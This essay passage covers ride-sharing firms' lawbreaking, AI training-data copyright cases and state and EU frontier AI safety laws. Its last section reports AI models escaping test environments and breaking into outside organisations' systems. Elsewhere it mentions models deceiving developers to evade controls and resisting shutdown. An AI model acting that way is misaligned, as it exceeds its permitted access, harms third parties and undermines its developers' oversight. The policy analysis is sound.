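Anderson and Davis used the better measure, and the drop in deaths was concentrated at night and at weekends, when people drink. But Uber's trips grow fastest in neighbourhoods that are changing in other ways, and the company controls the data. A modest reduction in deaths seems more likely than an increase, though the evidence isn't conclusive.

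Erhardt and colleagues estimated in 2019 that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco rose 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen 22 per cent without ride-sharing. Researchers had to collect the trip data from the companies' apps because the California Public Utilities Commission had let the companies file their reports confidentially.

Taxi drivers bore much of the cost. In Reason's *Smartphones vs. Taxi Drivers*, San Francisco drivers reported that their revenue had fallen by half, and other press reports suggested that this was only a slight exaggeration. Dubal puts the wages of both taxi and Uber drivers at roughly 65 per cent of the 2010 level.

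These studies measure the effects of ride-sharing, not the effects of offering it before it was legal. We can't credit the benefits to the companies' lawbreaking without knowing what would have happened if they had asked first. If California would have written the same rules anyway, the lawbreaking gave passengers 15 extra months of rides. If the CPUC would never have acted without thousands of people already using the apps, the lawbreaking was responsible for almost all the benefits. San Francisco's record on taxi reform makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

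### Was it wrong?

Kang thinks that this kind of lawbreaking can serve democracy. Rules that shelter an established trade can last for decades because few voters know about them. A company that openly defies them forces officials to decide whether the rules still make sense, after the public has tried the alternative and can judge it. He does not defend every such company. Electric scooter firms used similar tactics with less success, and he regards their failure as part of the same process, since the public can also reject the newcomer.

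Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) make the economic part of this argument in *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation*. A few taxi owners gain a lot from a cap on taxi numbers while each passenger loses a little, so only the owners organise. They also argue that ratings and tracking now protect passengers better than much of the old regulation did.

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, the philosopher Robert Hughes argues that the strategy is presumptively wrong in a democracy. A company expects others to respect its bank accounts, contracts and offices, which are its own only because of the law. Business regulations belong to the same system of property, since they set the terms on which competitors may use what they own. In his view, a company that breaks these regulations while relying on the rest of the system takes something from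 competitors who comply, much as a thief would.

He accepts that people may break plainly unjust laws, such as segregation laws. But he argues that a business must obey a rule it dislikes if the rule has a reasonable good-faith defence, if some democratic process exists for changing it, even a flawed one, and if the business itself relies on substantial property rights. He applies this to Philadelphia, where uberX and Lyft operated in violation of an injunction, and concludes that uberX was wrong to do so even though the city's taxi rules were open to serious criticism. In the Miami area, the two companies paid about $4 million in fines and kept operating, treating the penalties as a cost of doing business.

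The dispute is largely about how well the ordinary political process was working. San Francisco's medallion system survived five ballot initiatives between 1979 and 1996. Kang could cite this as proof that ordinary reform was hopeless, but it also means that voters could see the rules and had several chances to change them. Austin is even harder to reconcile with Kang's view, because the public there voted, and the companies left and then got the state to overrule the result.

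Hughes's argument also has problems. He wants to protect competitors who obey the law, but in San Francisco those competitors were taxi companies whose cabs often failed to turn up, particularly in poorer neighbourhoods. He can reply that the city should have dealt with passengers' complaints, rather than a company building its business on them. The best evidence for his point about competitors is Uber's experience in 2012, when it used licensed drivers while Lyft and SideCar used unlicensed ones to take customers. Uber complained to the regulator that this was unfair, but the regulator did not stop the two companies in time.

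## AI training data: copying before the courts had ruled

Companies that build AI models copied millions of books, articles, pictures and songs before any court had ruled on whether this was legal. They did most of this copying out of public view, whereas Uber and Lyft had operated in full view of the taxi companies. Few authors knew about it until September 2023, when *The Atlantic* published a searchable list of more than 180,000 pirated books that Meta and others had used. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week.

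The American dispute now largely concerns licences. Some developers pay for some of their training material, and copyright owners argue that these payments prove there is a market that unlicensed copying harms. Two trial judges rejected that argument in June 2025. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. It decided against the AI company and gave some support to the owners' argument about licensing.

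### Why training makes copies

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. To train one, a developer collects text with its own crawlers or downloads collections assembled by others. Its engineers remove duplicates and page menus and split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training program compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, then slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the right answer more likely. It does this for trillions of tokens.

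A developer copies a book when it downloads the file, again when it cleans the text, and again when it loads the tokens onto the training machines. Each copy needs permission or a defence. It is harder to say whether the finished model is also a copy, because its weights are not a collection of stored texts, yet it can memorise passages. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token extracts at least half the time. It had memorised very little of most other books they tested.

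### University datasets in commercial hands

The law professor Edward Lee traces AI training to university researchers who built large datasets for research. In 2009 a team led by Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, published ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that they had found through image search engines. They did not own the pictures and offered the collection for non-commercial research. In 2015 researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT gathered about 11,000 self-published books from a website that offered them free, and used them to train programs to process language.

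Nobody sued over these collections, and a researcher who copies for study has a good claim to fair use. Companies then used the same material in products. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on the Toronto books in 2018, and trained GPT-3, released in 2020, mostly on text collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web for researchers. The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was trained on images from lists compiled by LAION, the German non-profit that the photographer Robert Kneschke sued.

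Copying works without permission became normal among engineers when little money was at stake, and it stayed normal once the models were worth billions. Developers can fairly argue that they use the works for the same purpose as earlier researchers did, to find statistical patterns. But selling the models makes the use commercial and may change its effect on the market, and courts consider both when deciding whether a use is fair.

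### What developers did while the law was open

Developers followed several strategies at once, and some individual companies followed all of them.

AI developers used pirated books because books are long, well edited and hard to collect legally in bulk. In 2020 an independent programmer, Shawn Presser, released Books3, a collection taken from a pirate site, so that small developers could have the kind of data he believed OpenAI had. Anthropic and Meta used it, and both later downloaded far more from "shadow libraries" such as LibGen, which host millions of pirated books and papers.

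In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for safer ways to get books. It hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He contacted publishers about licences but did not pursue them. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Google had borrowed its books from libraries and returned them. By August 2026, according to Axios, critics were urging the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI firms for destroying books.

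Licensing began in earnest in July 2023, when OpenAI signed a deal with the Associated Press. News Corp, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, signed one with OpenAI in 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. HarperCollins offered authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000 a book for a three-year license, split evenly between author and publisher. The major record labels signed with several AI music companies in late 2025.

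Developers also took on their customers' legal risk. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business users of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the tools' output, and to pay any damages, if they kept the tools' filters on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises by the end of the year. Under record contracts, artists had borne the cost of uncleared samples, which made producers cautious. The AI developers' promises instead protected users, so a bank or law firm could adopt the tools before the courts had ruled.

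Developers also asked governments for protection. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that it was "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. In March 2025 it asked the White House to preserve developers' freedom to train on such material, and warned that America could otherwise lose the AI race to China.

### Anthropic and the pirated library

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on each use of the books separately.

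He found the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from the one they were written for. He compared the model to a reader who learns to write by studying other people's books. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also found that scanning the printed books was fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each copy and destroyed it after scanning it.

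Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from shadow libraries and kept them as a permanent collection, including books it had decided not to train on. Judge Alsup held that building this collection was not fair use, regardless of how Anthropic later used some of the books.

The judge then let the three writers represent the owners of all registered books in two of the pirated collections, which expanded the case to 482,460 works. Statutory damages would come to $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, and to about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. Anthropic asked an appeals court to reverse the class decision, but settled for $1.5 billion in August 2025 before that court had decided.

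Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the payment as about $3,000 a work, four times the ordinary minimum, before costs and lawyers' fees. Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April, and owners of only 1,802 works opted out. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

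The owners gave up only their claims over how Anthropic had copied and used their books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic does after that date, so the settlement is not a licence.

Anthropic could afford the settlement, and announced a $13 billion fundraising a week after disclosing it. Like MP3.com and unlike Napster, it had enough money to settle after a loss in court. It paid nothing for most of its pirated copies, because the class covered only books whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time. Anthropic paid for about one work for every 15 copies it had downloaded, though some of those copies were duplicates.

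### Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Richard Kadrey. He too found the training highly transformative. But he wrote that in many circumstances training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal, and that Meta had won because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments".

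The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but the evidence showed that even an expert could not get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, an argument Judge Chhabria rejected as circular.

Chhabria thought the authors should have argued that the model would flood the market with competing works. This theory, called market dilution, does not require the model to copy anyone's sentences. If a program can write thousands of passable romance novels a day, human romance novelists will sell fewer books, and the program can do this only because its developer copied their novels. He thought the theory could win many cases, but the authors had barely raised it and offered no useful evidence, so he could not decide the case on it.

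Alsup had rejected the same theory, writing that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person taught to write could not produce even a tiny fraction of what a model can. He is right about the scale, but Alsup's position has better support in precedent, since copyright has traditionally protected authors from copies of their work and not from rivals who learned from it. The fair use factor refers only to "the effect of the use" on the market, which fits either reading.

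The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup judged the pirated library as a use in its own right, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloading as a step towards training and judged it by that purpose. He did not rule on a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

### Ross and the Westlaw headnotes

The appeals ruling came in an older case about a much simpler product. A start-up called ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the leading legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each case. Thomson Reuters refused to license these to ROSS.

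ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from real opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and for these the passage labelled great was usually the one that Westlaw linked to the headnote. ROSS trained its program on the memos, but its users never saw a headnote.

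Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the next year because of the cost of the case. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use to a jury, but in February 2025 he ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed on 29 September 2026.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS could have written its own questions from ten million free court opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's answer to the argument that using the headnotes was quicker: "Unlike necessity,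 ease is not a justification for copying."

The court noted that ROSS's program was not generative and could only retrieve existing text. Chatbots write new text, so the ruling does not decide the cases about them. But the court did reject an argument that chatbot developers also make. ROSS had said that its copying was transformative because the headnotes served only as training material inside the company. The judges looked instead at what the program was being trained to do, which was to help people find law, as Westlaw does, and thought the use "minimally transformative, at best".

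Reactions to the ruling divided along familiar lines. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan expects the court's reasoning to spread.

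### Do lost training licences count as harm?

In its 1994 *Texaco* photocopying ruling, the court counted lost licence fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. If courts never counted these fees, a company could destroy a real licensing market by refusing to buy licences.

The AI rulings so far take different positions on training licences.

| Ruling | How transformative was the use? | Did lost training licences count? | Result |
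|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | Not transformative | Yes, a potential market was enough | For Thomson Reuters |
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Exceedingly | No | Training fair, pirated library not |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Highly | No | For Meta |
| *Ross*, appeals court, September 2026 | Minimally, at best | Apparently yes | For Thomson Reuters |

Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. Chhabria reasoned that owners do not lose a licence fee if the law never required anyone to pay it. Bibas had put the burden of proof on ROSS, and Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that ROSS had not produced enough evidence that there was no potential market for licensing training data.

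On appeal, the parties again disputed whether a market existed. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, ROSS argued that there could be none because nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters answered that ROSS had itself paid a contractor for training material after failing to get a licence.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the appeals judges as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". They reportedly added that such a market could exist even though Thomson Reuters had sold no such licences to outsiders, partly because the company was training its own products on the headnotes. Mills goes too far in concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Mills also writes that the Third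 Circuit affirmed part of the Anthropic case, which never went to that court. Brinsa attributes the ruling on market harm to ROSS's attempt to build a substitute for Westlaw, and Montgomery-Reeves's summary of the decision mentions competition and purpose but not licences. ROSS would probably have lost even without the finding on licences.

Lawyers on the owners' side seem to read the opinion the same way. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in the main case against OpenAI that cites *Ross* on transformative purpose but not in its section on licensing markets, where a clear ruling would have helped the group most.

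To make the owners' case, that section of the brief lists licensing agreements covering news, pictures, music and scholarly books, and argues that courts should plainly count a market this active under *Texaco*. It adds that a transformative purpose does not settle the matter, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation. That case concerned a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait based on a photograph, where both pictures served the same commercial purpose. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly concluded in a May 2025 report that unlicensed training should count against a developer where licences are available, but that the fourth factor may favour fair use where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable.

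The law professor Matthew Sag makes the opposing argument in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports neither side. He argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses at all, and that licences which grant access to material or avoid a lawsuit do not prove a broader market for permission to train. An AI company may pay a newspaper for a live feed, clean files or the right to display articles, and would want these even if training were free. Sag also considers licensing at the scale of the internet impossible.

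The Anthropic settlement suggests that the owners of nearly half a million books can be found. The administrator's notices reached owners of 99.5 per cent of the works, at an expected total cost of about $15 million, or $31 a work. But these were registered books with standard identifying numbers, and a payment of $3,000 gave people a reason to reply. No such register exists for billions of web pages, forum posts and snapshots. The Copyright Office's approach would deal with this by treating a novel differently from a forum post, but it would leave developers unsure about many works in between.

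The disagreement about licences depends on a disagreement about the purpose of the copying. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the New York court hearing the OpenAI case, has held since 2006 that lost licence fees do not count against fair use when the use is transformative. In that case, a publisher tried to license Grateful Dead concert posters for a history of the band, then reproduced them without a licence. It had paid for other pictures in the book, but the judges held that its willingness to pay did not defeat fair use. A judge who decides, as Alsup did, that the purpose of training is to learn how language works therefore need not consider the licence deals. But a judge who looks at the finished product, as the Third Circuit did, may find that a chatbot that answers questions about the news serves much the same purpose as a newspaper, and then the deals matter.

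### The fear of buying one licence

AI developers know about the danger of Gibson's doctrinal feedback, in which one firm's cautious purchase of licenses becomes evidence against the next firm. In March 2025, *The Atlantic* reported, from documents in the *Kadrey* case, that a Meta engineering director had warned colleagues that if the company licensed a single book, it could not rely on its fair use strategy.

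The message suggests that the loop can also discourage licensing, which Gibson's account does not predict. A company that expects its purchases to count against it has a reason not to buy licences, even if it is willing to pay. Meta also faced practical obstacles, which may have mattered more than the warning. It had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but Chhabria recorded that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors. Staff also complained that licensing was slow and expensive.

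It also proved unnecessary in that case, because Chhabria refused to count training licences. OpenAI has signed dozens of licensing deals while maintaining that it needs none of them for training. 2 Live Crew similarly offered to pay for "Oh, Pretty Woman" and then won the right to argue fair use.

*Ross* comes closer than any sampling case to the loop that Gibson described. ROSS copied the headnotes in the late 2010s, when hardly anyone sold licences to train AI. If Mills's quotation gives the court's reasoning correctly, the judges counted against ROSS a market that was still developing in 2026, partly through other companies' purchases.

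### Other countries

Japan's legislature acted before the technology reached the market. A 2018 amendment lets anyone use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying what it expresses, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. For example, the Agency for Cultural Affairs says a developer may not simply copy a database that its owner already sells for analysis. A licensing market therefore counts against copying only if it already exists for that particular use.

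In the European Union, a copyright owner can reserve the right to mine a work, and a developer must then get permission. This makes the licensing argument much simpler than in the United States, because the statute gives the owner a right to refuse, and the owner can sell permission. The hard questions are what form the refusal must take and whether the mining exception covers everything that happens in training.

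In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT would repeat almost exactly in response to simple requests. The court held that the model contained the lyrics and that storing them there was copying. It reasoned that the mining exception covers copies made to analyse a work, and that a model that retains the work goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. The ruling was not final.

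A week earlier, a London judge had taken nearly the opposite view of a different model. Getty Images, the picture agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim, about copying during training, because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its watermark appearing on some generated images, and it later got permission to appeal. The courts differed partly because GEMA could show that the model in its case reproduced its songs word for word.

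*Getty* did not settle whether training itself infringes copyright in Britain, and it showed developers that they could avoid a British ruling by training elsewhere. In December 2024 the British government had proposed an opt-out rule like the European one, but musicians and writers protested, and by March 2026 ministers no longer backed it.

### The American cases in December 2026

Rights holders had filed more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by June 2026 (Kupferschmid, 2026, *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*), and a litigation tracker listed 138 by late August. The main issue in most of them is fair use. According to Sag, Alsup and Chhabria are the only judges to have held that training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use.

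Music publishers led by Concord asked a California judge to stop Anthropic from training on their song lyrics while their case was pending, arguing that Anthropic was damaging the market for lyric licences. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025 because they were in effect asking her to define a market for training licences before anyone had decided whether training required a licence.

The largest case is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft together, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked him in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November. The defendants argue that their models learn from the works instead of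 reproducing them. The copyright owners argue that OpenAI copied the works without paying and used the copies to build products that compete with theirs.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 10.8 million works are at issue. If all of them qualified for statutory damages and OpenAI lost on every one, it would owe at least $8.1 billion. That is far more than Anthropic's settlement, though many of the works may not qualify.

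The federal government has not taken a consistent position. The day after the Copyright Office published its report in May 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. OpenAI now quotes the government's brief, one of 20 it cites in support of fair use. ROSS also tried to benefit from the political climate. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) describes a letter in which ROSS told the appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, but the argument failed.

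Congress has left the question to the courts. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand records showing whether a developer had used their work. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let people sue companies that train on their work without consent. Developers want neither bill, and most have not sought a statute that would expressly legalise training. Proposing such a statute would invite amendments requiring payment, whereas developers would owe no royalties if they won on fair use.

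## Frontier AI safety: company commitments that became statutes

AI developers have mostly avoided asking for a statute on training data. They wrote the first safety rules themselves, however, and legislators in California, New York and Brussels later made parts of those rules compulsory.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no law required a developer to check whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, mount a large cyberattack or act outside human control. General law applied, so a victim could have sued for negligence, but no court had said how much care a developer owed. The European Union was drafting its AI Act. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that legislators had meant the Act for applications of AI and added the underlying models only after ChatGPT's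 success.

Building a frontier model was clearly lawful, but nobody had settled on what terms companies could do it, and the US Congress still hasn't. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan as saying in 2026 that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems.

### Promises in place of law

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made commitments to the Biden White House that carried no penalty if broken. They promised to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, guard model weights against theft and publish what their models could and could not do.

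Two months later Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a developer's policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic promised to test models at set intervals during training for a list of warning signs. A model that showed these signs would need stricter safeguards before release. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until they were.

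OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023. It graded models from low to critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024 but left many of the safeguards for later.

That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish such a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set for themselves. Firms followed this interim norm unevenly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for a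 final version by three months. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety details. Google denied it, and the parliamentarians had no power to enforce the promises.

### The fight over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener tried to turn the promises into law in 2024. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. Wiener argued that he was only asking the largest companies to do the testing they had already promised.

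OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill anyway. OpenAI said the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After getting several of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

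Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the cost of training a model is a poor measure of its danger, and commissioned a report from a group of experts. The report stressed transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Wiener to try again. His new bill, SB 53, left out the parts the companies had fought hardest. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that it dropped the requirements for a "kill switch" and third-party audits.

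Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states.

### Which promises became law

The EU's code of practice, which experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, has a safety chapter as well as the one on copyright. The safety chapter covers the extra duties the AI Act places on developers of the most powerful models.

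| | Company promises, 2023–24 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Voluntary | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Code voluntary; fines under the Act possible since August 2026 |
| Written policy | Company publishes it | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it | Must follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office |
| Who sets the risk limits | Company | Company | Company | Company, for at least four named risks |
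| Duty to stop | Promised | None | None | Yes, if risk exceeds the company's limits |
| Outside testing | Promised | Must describe its use | Must describe its use | Required, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | Loose promise to share information | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | None | $1 million a violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

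Legislators adopted the frameworks' basic form, a written policy with limits that the company chooses. California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework describing how it approaches a list of subjects. Most of these subjects, such as the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, the protection of model weights, and who inside the company decides, were already in the companies' policies. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so its rules cover more models.

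California also added duties that the companies had not taken on. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier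 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the main additions concern incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and supervision. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, a power that California did not create.

The EU code is the only one of the three that retains the Seoul commitment to stop if a model's risks are too high. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must explain them to the AI Office, which can disagree.

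A company with an undemanding policy can therefore comply with the American laws by following that policy. California specifies the subjects a policy must cover but lets the company decide how strict to be. States had also written ride-sharing laws around what Uber already did, but those laws at least set the amount of insurance. Anthropic's settlement with book authors cost it 1,500 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

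People can also dispute whether a company has followed its own policy. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated high on cyber risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI, which had written the framework and had the first say on what it meant, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods.

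### Rewriting the policies

Developers repeatedly revised their frameworks, tightening some parts and loosening others. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangers and wrote that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Shortly before, it had narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights from some employees with access to the systems handling them. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover harmful manipulation and the possibility that a model might resist being shut down.

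The largest retreat came after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. It would now delay only if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also made a new promise to publish detailed reports on the risks of its models every few months. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that promising to stop alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

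SB 53 did not prevent this. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not limit how far the company may weaken it. Anthropic's change may not even have affected its legal duties, because in December 2025 the company had published a separate compliance document for California and kept its original policy as a voluntary one. Making promises binding gives companies a reason to promise less in the binding document. The public may still be better off, because a company could previously ignore its whole policy without breaking the law.

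### Preemption and campaign money

Companies that disliked state AI rules asked the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this amounted to a threat of lawsuits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) dates the order to 11 December 2025, days before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act.

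In June 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought their plan did too little about AI's dangers. The opposing coalition grew over the summer. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They wanted the government to set binding standards, and argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

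Both sides also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes having different AI rules in each state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

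Uber and Lyft asked their passengers to write to city hall. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users but have rarely asked them to lobby on safety law, probably because such laws don't visibly affect what users get. The companies rely on political spending instead, though candidates can campaign against the donors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite their newsletter's forecast that AI spending in the 2028 elections will far exceed that of the 2026 midterms.

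### Models under test that entered other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations, and by September it had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the tests were meant to be simulations but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

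It is unclear which law, if any, the companies broke. SB 53 requires a report when a company loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured, or when the harm amounts to a catastrophe. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A break-in that injures nobody does not obviously qualify. Criminal laws against hacking generally depend on intent, and nobody at either company intended a break-in.

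The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that refusing to supply information is punishable on its own. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

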